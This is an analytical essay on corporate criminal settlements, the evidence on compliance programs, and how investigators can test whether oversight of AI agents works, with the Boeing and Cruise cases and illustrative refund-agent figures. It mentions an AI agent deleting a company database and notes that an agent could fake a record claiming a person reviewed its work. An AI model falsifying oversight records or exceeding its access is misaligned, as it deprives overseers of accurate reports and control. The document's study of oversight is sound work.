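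Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that between 10 and 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This share of settlements can be very different from the rate at which companies reoffend. If prosecutors reach 40 settlements in a year and six are with companies that had settled before, the share is 15 percent. But if 600 companies had settled in earlier years, those six would be only 1 percent of them.

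Even an accurate rate of repeat offending would need to be compared with the rate at similar companies that prosecutors had convicted or left alone. A bank with 200,000 employees is likely to have more crimes for prosecutors to find than a small manufacturer, whether or not it has signed an agreement. Better detection also distorts the figures, because a company whose new compliance program works may discover and report another crime and so count as a repeat offender, while a company with a cosmetic program finds nothing and appears to have reformed.

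The rate of repeat offending also depends on what counts as the same company. General Motors (GM) admitted in 2015 that it had failed to tell its regulator about a deadly defect. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, GM's deferred prosecution agreement included a $900 million forfeiture and a monitor who reviewed, among other things, how information from lawsuits reached the people who decided on recalls. Eight years later, GM's self-driving car subsidiary, Cruise, gave the same regulator an incomplete report of a crash. Counting Cruise as a separate company would make it and GM two first offenders instead of one repeat offender.

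### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS, a flight-control system that could automatically push the plane's nose down.

Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group responsible for pilot training that MCAS worked only in an unusual high-speed maneuver. It later extended the system to nearly the aircraft's whole speed range, and two of its technical pilots deceived the group about this change. Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than computer-based training, which would save airlines the cost of simulator sessions and make the plane easier to sell.

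In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. It also promised an anti-fraud program covering all its operations, but there was no independent monitor.

Boeing improved its compliance department and trained staff to be open with regulators, but prosecutors later concluded that it had not extended its compliance program far enough into its factories. Boeing relies on records in which workers stamp each job as complete when it certifies to the FAA that each new aircraft is airworthy. It had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping and responded with training and announcements but, according to the Department of Justice, did not adequately test whether they worked.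 In April 2024 Boeing disclosed that workers at its South Carolina plant had stamped jobs they had not finished. The compliance department had also taken no part in risk assessments that identified work done out of order as a danger.

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors said that May that Boeing had breached the agreement. In July they proposed a guilty plea that included a further $243.6 million fine, an independent monitor and a requirement to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the choice of monitor.

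Prosecutors then gave up on a conviction and signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing in May 2025. The company agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing on November 6, 2025, though he disagreed with the decision to drop it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he wrote that the agreement "does not even pretend" to meet the need for a truly independent monitor. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession. But appeals court precedent did not allow him to refuse a dismissal merely because he thought prosecutors had misjudged the public interest.

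The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026. It held that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal, and that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because that agreement no longer bound anyone. The families' lawyer complained that the same court had rejected an earlier challenge as premature (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The prosecution ended without a conviction, although prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

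The evidence about Boeing's reform comes largely from prosecutors. They first argued that the company needed a monitor, and a year later that it had made enough progress to do without one. Boeing never had a monitor under these agreements, so neither conclusion rested on a monitor's findings.

### Cruise

Cruise built self-driving cars and ran them as a robotaxi service, so it was both developer and deployer. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

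The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video later that day, but its written report omitted the dragging, and so did a second report ten days after the crash.

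In November 2024 Cruise signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement on a criminal charge that concerned the false report, not how the car drove. It paid a $500,000 fine and promised a safety compliance program and annual reports to prosecutors. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, lists the reasons for leniency. Cruise had investigated itself and published the findings, given prosecutors information they could not otherwise have obtained, and parted ways with the employees it held responsible. Because it offered to cooperate only after learning of the government's investigation, its case would probably fall into the third group under the current policy, where prosecutors have the most discretion.

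California had already revoked Cruise's permit, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and NHTSA had imposed a $1.5 million penalty. ABC News' *NHTSA* reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update and had to give the regulator a plan for better crash reporting.

Claims Journal (2025) reports that about a month after the agreement, GM announced it would close the robotaxi business because of its development costs and absorb Cruise into its other operations. Cruise had promised a safety program but would soon stop carrying passengers, so its case offers almost no evidence on whether such an agreement makes an AI company safer.

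### The arguments for and against

Defenders of deferred prosecution agreements point to the damage severe punishment can do. Armour and colleagues note that it can bankrupt a company and put people who had no part in the crime out of work. An agreement keeps the company running and can require changes that a fine cannot.

Another reason, according to Langevoort, is that the penalties a company can expect are often too low to make it invest enough in compliance by itself. He cites an estimate by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that the average penalty for foreign bribery was nine times too low, given how seldom the authorities detect it. If the government cannot raise penalties that far, requiring better controls may be the next best option, provided the controls work.

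Leniency may also expose crimes sooner. LexBlog reports that several companies avoided prosecution by reporting themselves in the months after the 2025 revision. The report does not show how many would have come forward anyway.

Critics doubt that anyone checks the reforms properly. Armour and colleagues quote Judge Jed Rakoff, who called the compliance measures in these agreements "often little more than window-dressing". They also cite Miriam Baer, a law professor, who objected that prosecutors traditionally did not audit compliance. Both criticisms predate the department's 2017 guidance, which gave prosecutors detailed questions about whether a compliance program works.

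Prosecutors rarely find that a company has breached its agreement. Two examples are Boeing and the telecoms company Ericsson, which pleaded guilty in 2023 after prosecutors found that it had broken a 2019 agreement. Such findings may be rare because most companies keep their promises or because prosecutors seldom look hard enough. Boeing's case somewhat supports the critics, because prosecutors declared the breach only after the agreement's term had ended, and the company still avoided a conviction.

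The argument that deferred prosecution agreements lead companies to disclose information is stronger than the argument that they lead companies to reform. Prosecutors can tell immediately whether a company has told them something new, but they may have to monitor it for years to know whether it has reformed.

### When an AI company offers to reform

Cruise's case shows that employees can create criminal liability by giving a regulator an incomplete account of harm an AI agent caused, even if nobody intended the harm. A company that does not yet know what its agent did can say so in its first report and correct it after reading the logs.

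If there was a crime, prosecutors should ask whether the promised reforms reach the part of the business where the harm began. Boeing's compliance department improved while problems continued in its factories. If an AI agent deleted records because it had too much access, a course on responsible AI for office staff would not fix the problem. The agreement could require the company to restrict that access by a set date and have the restriction tested by someone the company did not choose.

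A deferred prosecution agreement with only the deployer or only the developer may leave part of the oversight problem unfixed, because neither company can commit the other to doing its share.

Reform after an incident should not reduce a company's share of the loss. If a deployer starts monitoring its agent a month after the agent cost a customer $300,000, the monitoring may earn the company a lower criminal penalty. But it gives a civil court no reason to shift any of the $300,000 to the developer, because it did nothing to prevent the loss. The company also risks little by improving, since American courts generally do not let claimants use later safety measures to prove earlier negligence.

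Admissions are riskier. Boeing's proposed plea agreement would have barred it from contradicting the facts it had admitted, even in other lawsuits. If a deployer accepted a similar term and admitted that nobody had read its agent's alerts, the victim and the developer could both use that admission to argue that the deployer should pay more.

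## Do compliance programs prevent wrongdoing or only appear to?

The sentencing guidelines and most deferred prosecution agreements are based on the assumption that compliance programs reduce wrongdoing. Researchers had barely tested that assumption when the guidelines took effect in 1991, and the early large studies did not support it. Later research suggests that some measures work, but several of the most common ones have little effect.

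### The early evidence

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) lists American laws that reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal program. These include the sentencing guidelines, the Environmental Protection Agency's penalty policy, securities rules on supervising brokers, and employment discrimination law. Krawiec argued that there was little evidence such programs deter misconduct, and that many might exist only for show. If so, companies that profit from wrongdoing can buy legal protection cheaply, while honest companies have to pay for codes of conduct and training they may not need in case a court later asks why they had none.

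She objected to the legal weight that courts and agencies gave to compliance programs nobody had shown to work. She did not think every program was a sham, and she accepted that most managers want to obey the law.

More than 90 percent of the 500 largest American companies had an ethics code. Some studies found that codes improve behavior, but they often asked people whether they thought codes mattered, or gave them imaginary dilemmas. Many other studies found no effect, though a good number had the same flaws. To try to avoid these flaws, Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies in 2001, for about an hour each. They could not give specific examples of the code changing what they did, and some had never consulted it. This is still weak evidence, since an employee who never considers taking a bribe may not know whether the code influenced them.

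Krawiec found only three large studies of fuller programs like the one in the guidelines. M. Cash Mathews examined the cases that four federal agencies brought against 485 corporations from 1973 through 1980, and found that neither a company's code nor the way it enforced the code bore much relation to its violations. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the firm's reputation had more violations. A 1997 study by Marie McKendall and a co-author found no deterrent effect.

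The most thorough of the three, which McKendall published with Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers in 2002, compared companies' programs with their workplace safety violations. It covered every element of the guidelines except appointing a specific person to run the program. The programs had no effect on violations overall, and companies with more of the elements had more willful and repeat violations. McKendall and her colleagues suspected that some companies were using programs to hide managers' involvement or to limit liability. But a company might also build a larger program because inspectors keep finding violations.

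Krawiec's review of diversity training had a similar result. Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn had reviewed twenty studies and found that training often made people more aware of diversity issues, but they found little sign that it changed attitudes or behavior.

### Why recorded violations can mislead

Most of these studies count detected violations, which can make a good program look bad because it finds more of the wrongdoing. Counts of repeat offenders have the same problem. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a study's result.

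| Company | Actual violations | Share detected | Violations on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Program that works | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Cosmetic program | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Program that discourages complaints | 100 | 5% | 5 |

A researcher who saw only the last column would rank the program that works as the worst of the four and the one that silences employees as the best.

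Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found in 1999 that grievance procedures for discrimination increased complaints inside organizations but hardly changed complaints to outside agencies and courts. Krawiec warns against reading the increase as more discrimination, because employees may simply have felt safer complaining. She concludes that the procedures' effect on discrimination is hard to know.

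The safety study is less exposed to this problem because inspectors, not the companies, record the violations. But employee complaints can prompt inspections, so a company that encourages its staff to speak up may still have a longer record of violations.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone reporting misconduct. They also need a comparison group, since companies choose whether to adopt a program and may adopt one because they are unusually careful or because they are already in trouble.

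### Studies with better comparisons

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) cite a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly that meets both requirements fairly well. The researchers followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and measured the share of managers who were women or Black, using workforce figures employers file with the federal government. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did little to raise that share. The measures that worked best made somebody responsible for results, for example through a plan with hiring goals and a timetable. Such responsibility is close to the one element of the guidelines that the 2002 safety study left out.

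The share of women and Black people in management is only an indirect measure of discrimination, since it also depends on who applies and who leaves. But an employer can't improve the figure by discouraging complaints.

Two studies of environmental regulation examined what happens after companies promise to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that plants that voluntarily reported their violations and committed to self-policing later improved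 both their legal compliance and their environmental performance.

These results support voluntary reporting more than they support deferred prosecution agreements, which companies sign under threat of prosecution. They also suggest that rewards for self-policing work alongside inspections but cannot replace them. Some of the improvement may reflect which plants chose to report, since a manager who already intends to fix a problem has less to lose by reporting it.

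*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) used records from a large provider of hotlines and other internal reporting channels. Companies whose employees made more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. On this evidence, a rise in hotline calls is usually a good sign rather than a sign that conduct is getting worse. The study can't show that the hotlines prevented the fines, because employees may report more at companies where managers already deal with problems.

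### Why companies favor visible measures

Krawiec argues that codes and training courses are popular, even if they do little, partly because the law is vague. In 1964, for example, Congress banned discrimination at work without defining it or explaining how employers could prove they had complied. Executives rarely read statutes, so they rely on lawyers, consultants and human resources staff to tell them what the law requires.

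Those advisers earn more when the risk looks large and the remedy is something they sell. In the 1980s personnel journals warned of an explosion of lawsuits over wrongful dismissal, while a RAND study put the yearly cost of jury trials in such cases at $2.56 per worker. Krawiec doesn't accuse the advisers of lying, since people easily persuade themselves that what suits them is also good for the client, especially when the evidence is ambiguous.

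Managers have their own reasons to prefer visible measures. A training course, unlike a hiring target, leaves their power to hire and fire intact. Compliance departments gain staff and status from larger programs. Once most of an industry has adopted the same measures, judges with little time or expertise tend to treat them as the standard of reasonable care.

The sentencing guidelines developed in a similar way. Early drafts gave no credit for compliance programs. The Commission added it after business groups, including the Business Roundtable, lobbied for it. Some people in the industry called the result "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991", suggesting that it would create work for consultants.

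This account explains how useless measures could spread, but useful ones could spread in the same way, so the fact that someone profits from a measure doesn't show whether it prevents harm. The account still gives courts a reason not to treat common industry practice as evidence that the practice works. The law on AI oversight is about as vague now as discrimination law was in the 1960s, and companies that sell monitoring software and audits will help decide which practices count as normal.

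### When courts accept procedures without checking them

Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger traced how professional advice became law. From the 1960s to the 1980s, articles in personnel and legal journals told employers that an internal grievance procedure would protect them in discrimination cases. This advice had almost no legal basis. Before 1986, employers had raised the defense in 13 cases, and courts in only six of them showed any willingness to consider it.

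Employers adopted the procedures anyway. Then, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court suggested that a grievance procedure might help an employer if it was better than the bank's, which apparently required victims to complain first to their supervisor. Employers raised this defense in 116 later cases in the study. Courts indicated in 91 percent of those cases that a well-designed procedure could protect an employer, and the procedure did protect the employer in 36 percent.

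Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for judicial deference, their term for when a judge treats a company's policy or procedure as a sign that the company did not discriminate, without seriously asking whether the policy or procedure works. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to decide something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motive.

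Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to study who won. They had selected every fiftieth case from a legal database, and trained law students recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of policies and practices, from grievance procedures to layoff plans. In one case, an appeals court held a dismissed worker's failure to use the hospital's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless.

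By 1999, judges deferred to at least one procedure in more than 35 percent of trial court opinions. Of the procedures that judges took into account, they accepted about half without real scrutiny.

Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the cases. Krieger and colleagues' statistical model controls for the type of claim, the court, the year and several other factors. It implies that if an employee had a 50 percent chance of winning something, one procedure that the judge did not examine would reduce that chance to about 25 percent. A procedure that the judge examined and found adequate would reduce it to about 23 percent, so employers gained nearly as much from an unexamined procedure as from one found adequate. If the judge found the procedure inadequate, the employee's chance would rise to about 99 percent.

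Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of causation is uncertain. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its policies to make the opinion more persuasive. Two findings make this explanation less likely. The link was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for employees more often. It also appeared in rulings on whether to dismiss intentional discrimination claims before trial, where judges must give the employee the benefit of any doubt. Neither finding rules out the simpler possibility that employees with weak cases both lose more often and give judges less reason to examine the employer's procedures.

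An experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2013) offers some support for the idea that procedures influence judgment directly, though the participants were volunteers and not judges deciding real cases. The researchers described imaginary companies to them. When the description included diversity programs, white people and men thought the company treated women and minorities more fairly, even when the facts showed otherwise.

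This research shows that procedures can help an employer in court whether or not they prevent discrimination, but none of it measured how much discrimination took place. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law* goes further, arguing that companies' responses to civil rights law have changed what judges regard as compliance.

### The defense to harassment claims

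The closest precedent for reducing a company's civil liability because of its procedures comes from two 1998 Supreme Court decisions, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer is normally vicariously liable when a supervisor harasses an employee. But if the supervisor took no official action against the employee, such as firing or demoting her, the employer can escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm.

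The defense removes the employer's liability completely, so an employee whose supervisor harassed her may receive nothing from the company. The Supreme Court did not say that a written policy was always necessary or enough by itself, but Krawiec found that many lower courts treated it as both.

In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency that had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer had a policy requiring employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do" (quoted in Krieger and colleagues). Another employer lost the defense the same year because its general policy against discrimination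 did not specifically address sexual harassment.

Krawiec writes that employers responded to the 1998 decisions by adopting even more grievance procedures. It is harder to establish whether this reduced harassment. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) followed 805 companies over 32 years and looked at the number of women in management, on the theory that harassment drives women out. The number of women managers fell after companies introduced grievance procedures, and also after training that told all employees which behavior was forbidden. It rose after training that taught managers to recognize problems and step in. If the number of women managers is a fair guide to harassment, the defense has rewarded employers for some programs that may make harassment worse.

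The defense would also fit AI agents poorly. A person whose orders an agent wrongly cancels usually has no complaint procedure to use beforehand, and may not know that an agent was involved. Without that second requirement, the deployer could avoid liability just by proving reasonable care, and a victim who did nothing wrong would bear the loss.

The exception for official actions is another difficulty, because a court that applied it to AI agents might rarely allow the defense. A supervisor who fires somebody uses power that only the company could have given him. An AI agent that makes a payment or deletes a file generally does the same, because it uses access the deployer gave it.

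A narrower rule on punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, may be a better model. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer's good-faith efforts to obey discrimination law can protect it from punitive damages for its managers' actions, but the employee can still recover compensation. This matches the economic case for giving credit for compliance programs, which justifies smaller penalties but not paying the victim less. However, courts have accepted policies and training courses as evidence of good faith under this rule too, so judges still need to check whether the measures work.

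### Which features have evidence behind them

The best-supported compliance practices are making a particular person responsible for a result that others can measure, training managers to intervene, and combining self-policing with outside inspection. Some evidence also supports reporting channels when employees use them. The case for ethics codes and general staff training rests mostly on assumption.

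Many people also believe that leadership matters more than any formal measure. In one survey, 98.8 percent of managers ranked support from top management above codes and training as a way to encourage ethical conduct. They may be right, but researchers cannot easily test this belief, and a court would find it hard to verify.

None of these studies involved AI agents, and their results apply better to some parts of an oversight program than to others. Training employees to review an agent's actions carefully has the same weakness as other training, because it works only if people change what they do. A technical limit, such as a login that doesn't let the agent delete the database, doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, and an inspector can confirm it in a minute by trying the deletion.

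Even a company that chooses effective measures may aim them at the wrong risks. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, argues that most large organizations build their programs around areas where authorities have been active, such as bribery, money laundering, antitrust and privacy. These often differ from the main risks of the company's business. She also criticizes programs that accept some misconduct as inevitable, because research on behavior suggests that small violations can lead to larger ones. She wants companies to start instead from their purpose, the risks of pursuing it, and their own ethical standards.

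Her examples show that companies can spend heavily without solving the problem. JPMorgan added more than 3,000 compliance staff after one trading scandal, and large companies continue to offend after such investments. HSBC paid $1.256 billion in 2012 to settle a money laundering case. In January 2018, about a month after that settlement agreement expired, the bank signed another and paid over $100 million, this time over fraud. That fits her argument that a program built around one enforcement priority can miss other risks, but a very large bank with an average program might also have two such cases.

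Martinez argues for a way to design programs but doesn't test whether the redesigned ones work better. Her approach could also make cosmetic programs harder to expose. A court can compare a company with a published standard, but a company that defines its own purpose and risks can define them to suit what it already does. And a company that tolerates no mistakes may lead its employees to hide them.

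Her point about priorities is still useful for AI agents. European regulators already enforce the AI Act's labeling duties but not yet most of its oversight duties, so a company that set its priorities by enforcement would start with labeling. PocketOS's purpose was to keep car rental bookings available, so a compliance program based on that purpose would have started with backups and with the token that could delete the database.

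## How can an investigator tell whether AI oversight worked in practice?

Anyone who wants to credit a company for good oversight has to find out whether it worked. Federal prosecutors have had a guide for judging ordinary compliance programs since 2017, and since December 3, 2026 they have also had instructions covering companies that use AI. Neither document defines a passing standard, so investigators spend most of their effort choosing evidence that can answer the questions in them.

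### The Justice Department's guide

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) starts with three questions about a company's compliance program. Is the program well designed? Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, meaning with enough resources and authority for it to function? Does it work in practice? The Criminal Division wrote the guide for its own prosecutors, who take account of the company's size, industry and other circumstances. The department's antitrust prosecutors ask the same questions and have no formula for combining the answers.

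Good, Dunn and Wykowska (2024), in *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, date the latest edition of the Justice Department's compliance guide for prosecutors to September 23, 2024, and note that companies also use it to predict how prosecutors would judge them. That edition added questions about AI, which Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* traces to a directive from Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general. Among other things, prosecutors now consider whether someone could use AI to fake approvals and documents. Oversight records could be faked in the same way, since an AI agent that writes refund letters could also write a note confirming that a person reviewed the refund.

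Holland & Knight (2024) lists the other additions. Prosecutors ask how the company limits unintended consequences and reckless misuse, whether controls keep the AI to its intended purposes, and how the company checks that the AI is reliable and lawful in use. They also ask about employee training, who is accountable for the AI, and what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess it.

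A company needs figures to answer the question about the baseline. Suppose clerks used to issue 10,000 refunds a year and got 30 wrong. An agent that issues 200,000 a year and gets 200 wrong has a third of the clerks' error rate but makes nearly seven times as many mistakes. A company that looked only at the rate might cut its review staff when it had more mistakes to correct.

### The December 2026 memo

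Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the newer instructions as a memo to all US attorneys. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), the memo supplements the guide and creates no new legal obligations. It uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence", but the definition is broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary business software.

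Blanche told prosecutors to look at what a company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that a program is effective. In the Department of Justice (2026) announcement, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, asked companies to limit agents' authority, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

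In the memo's most concrete test, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and warned about, and of what the AI did. According to Robinson, the illustrative questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve the evidence once an investigation begins.

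Blanche singled out zero data retention, an arrangement in which the model's provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. A medical clinic may have good privacy reasons for choosing it. But the clinic's own logs may then be the only full record of what its agent did, so prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. The arrangement also weakens the developer's oversight by making it harder to notice the same failure at forty customers.

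Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the DOJ memo's statement that prosecutors may credit a program based on the company's risks even if it did not prevent the misconduct. Finding the problem early enough to fix and report it can be strong evidence that the program was working. Civil courts don't have to follow the memo, but a judge deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care could use the same questions.

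### Paper evidence and evidence of performance

Companies can usually answer the first question, about design, with documents. Answering the other two requires records of what people and agents did. The table shows this difference for each of the three parts of an oversight program.

| Part of the program | Paper evidence | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: logs | A policy of logging every action | The share of the agent's actions that appear in the logs |
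| Monitoring: alerts | A list of alert types and a contract with a monitoring vendor | The share of alerts that a person reviewed, and how fast, including at night and on weekends |
| Training | Attendance lists and quiz scores | The share of planted errors that trained staff caught; how long they took to stop the agent in an unannounced drill |
| Procedures: approval | A rule that certain actions need approval | How often approvers refused, and how long they looked before deciding |
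| Procedures: access | A written limit on what the agent may reach | What the agent's login can do when a tester tries it |
| Procedures: correction | An incident response plan | How many near misses led to a change, how soon, and whether the same thing happened again |

Most of these figures can mislead. A company can't use its logs alone to work out what share of actions it logged, because the missing actions aren't in them. The investigator needs a second source, such as the bank's list of payments or the cloud provider's list of commands. Some agents may be missing from the logs altogether. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that people in most organizations now use agents without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

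A company can improve its alert figures by setting the software to raise fewer alerts. To test for this, the investigator can check how many harmful actions already known from complaints set off an alert. The investigator should also compare review times with how quickly the agent can do damage. Reviewing every alert within an hour would be excellent for an agent that drafts purchase orders for the next morning, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Only a block or a confirmation step could have prevented that loss, and fast review would mainly have helped with recovery.

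Planted test cases are harder to manipulate if reviewers don't know which cases are tests and the cases resemble real mistakes. The company also needs to plant enough of them. If reviewers catch all of 20 planted errors, they could still be missing up to about 14 percent of such errors, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If they catch all of 100, that figure falls to about 3 percent.

Investigators can test a developer in the same way. Its paper evidence is a safety policy and a published description of the model's testing. Its performance evidence includes whether bad test results ever delayed or changed a release, and how many days passed between the first customer complaint about dangerous behavior and a fix or warning. If an integrator advertises a block on destructive commands, a tester can send the product such commands on a dummy system and count how many get through.

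### Two firms with the same policy

Suppose two retailers use the same agent to issue refunds and have the same oversight policy. The policy requires them to log every refund, review every alert within an hour, and have a trained employee check the order history before approving any refund above $500. An investigator collects three months of records from each firm and rechecks a random sample of the refunds that employees approved.

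| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds in the bank's records | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Of these, found in the agent's logs | 39,800 (99.5%) | 31,200 (78%) |
| Alerts | 400 | 400 |
| Alerts reviewed within an hour | 372 (93%) | 88 (22%) |
| Refunds sent for approval | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Refunds that approvers refused | 90 (1.5%) | 3 (0.05%) |
| Typical time spent on an approval | 40 seconds | 3 seconds |
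| Wrong refunds in a sample of 500 approved ones | 2 | 9 |
| Near misses that led to a change | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The two programs are the same on paper, so they are equally well designed, but the approval times show a difference in effort. At those speeds, Firm A spent about 67 hours on approvals over the three months and Firm B spent five. Firm B's three seconds per approval is too little time to open a customer's order history and read it.

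The random sample helps show whether Firm B refused only three refunds because its agent hardly ever made a mistake or because its approvers missed the mistakes. Nine wrong refunds in 500 suggest that about 108 of all the refunds Firm B approved were wrong. If its three refusals were all justified, the agent proposed about 111 wrong refunds and the approvers caught 3 percent of them. The same calculation for Firm A gives about 24 wrong approvals and 90 justified refusals, so its approvers caught about 79 percent. Because the samples are small, Firm A's true catch rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, but Firm B's is very unlikely to be above 6 percent.

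Suppose Firm B approves a refund to the wrong account and the customer sues. Firm B may raise a common causation defense, that a careful reviewer would also have missed the mistake. Firm A's record is evidence against that defense. Its reviewers checked the same product's work under the same policy and caught most of the errors, so proper review would probably have caught this one, unless it was unusually hard to spot.

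The agent proposed wrong refunds at nearly the same rate at both firms, about 1.9 percent, so the cause is more likely to be the product than how either firm set it up. The next step would be to find out what the developer knew about the problem.

### The case for measuring results, and why companies avoid it

Many regulators and companies judge a compliance program by how much the company spends on it or whether it follows common industry practice. Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, call this "hope-based compliance". They argue that an untested program offers only a hope of preventing misconduct, and that without test data judges and prosecutors cannot easily tell effective programs from cosmetic ones. The weak record of codes and general training in ordinary compliance programs supports their argument. They also found, in public sources on the 100 largest American companies,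 that almost all the companies described an extensive compliance program but few disclosed any systematic attempt to measure its effects.

The main objection is that measuring creates evidence for plaintiffs. Suppose a deployer plants 50 errors and its reviewers miss 20 of them. If an agent harms a customer before the deployer has improved its reviews, the customer's lawyer can show that the deployer knew its reviewers were missing 40 percent of errors. A competitor that never ran the test has no such evidence against it. Garrett and Mitchell call this the "compliance trap", and they think it often makes ignorance the rational choice for a company. Companies also have internal reasons to avoid tests, since the results may embarrass the staff who built the program and there may be no budget to replace it.

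Regulators may also avoid testing a program they imposed, because the test might show that it does little. Even when somebody examines a program, others may not learn from it. Siemens pleaded guilty to foreign bribery charges in 2008 and spent four years under two monitors, who had the power to test its new compliance system. In 2014 reporters asked for the monitors' reports. The Justice Department opposed the request, arguing in part that publication would give competitors a "free roadmap" to building an effective program.

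The objection is weaker for AI agents than for ordinary compliance. If a company never tests whether its salespeople pay bribes, a plaintiff may find little evidence. But if a deployer keeps logs, the plaintiff's expert can sample them at random, as the investigator did at Firm B. A deployer that doesn't sample its logs first therefore gains little and loses the chance to fix the problem. It could prevent the expert from sampling by keeping no logs, which is why the memo's question about records matters so much.

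According to the memo, weak controls also don't necessarily prove criminal intent under most statutes. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, though, so bad test results can still hurt the company's defense in civil court. The rule that usually keeps safety improvements made after the harm out of evidence would not exclude a test the company ran beforehand.

Garrett and Mitchell would require companies to report their efforts to test their programs. In exchange, the law would make the test data privileged and bar the use of the required reports in lawsuits. Watchdog groups resist such protection because they expect companies to use it to hide wrongdoing. If the privilege covered only planted tests, an AI agent's victim could still use the agent's logs. But the privilege would conceal whether the company knew its reviewers were failing, which could decide a claim for punitive damages.

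They also suggest that companies in the same field test their programs together. This would suit AI agents well, because thousands of deployers may use one product. If they planted the same errors, each would learn whether catching 79 percent of them is good or poor. At present, a court that heard one company's figure would have little to compare it with.

### Approval by habit

Human approval is likely to become less effective as agents improve, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. An approver who reviews 200 refunds a day from Firm A's agent sees about four wrong ones. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.1 percent, the approver sees about one wrong refund every five working days. Refusals also become too rare to show whether the approver is paying attention.

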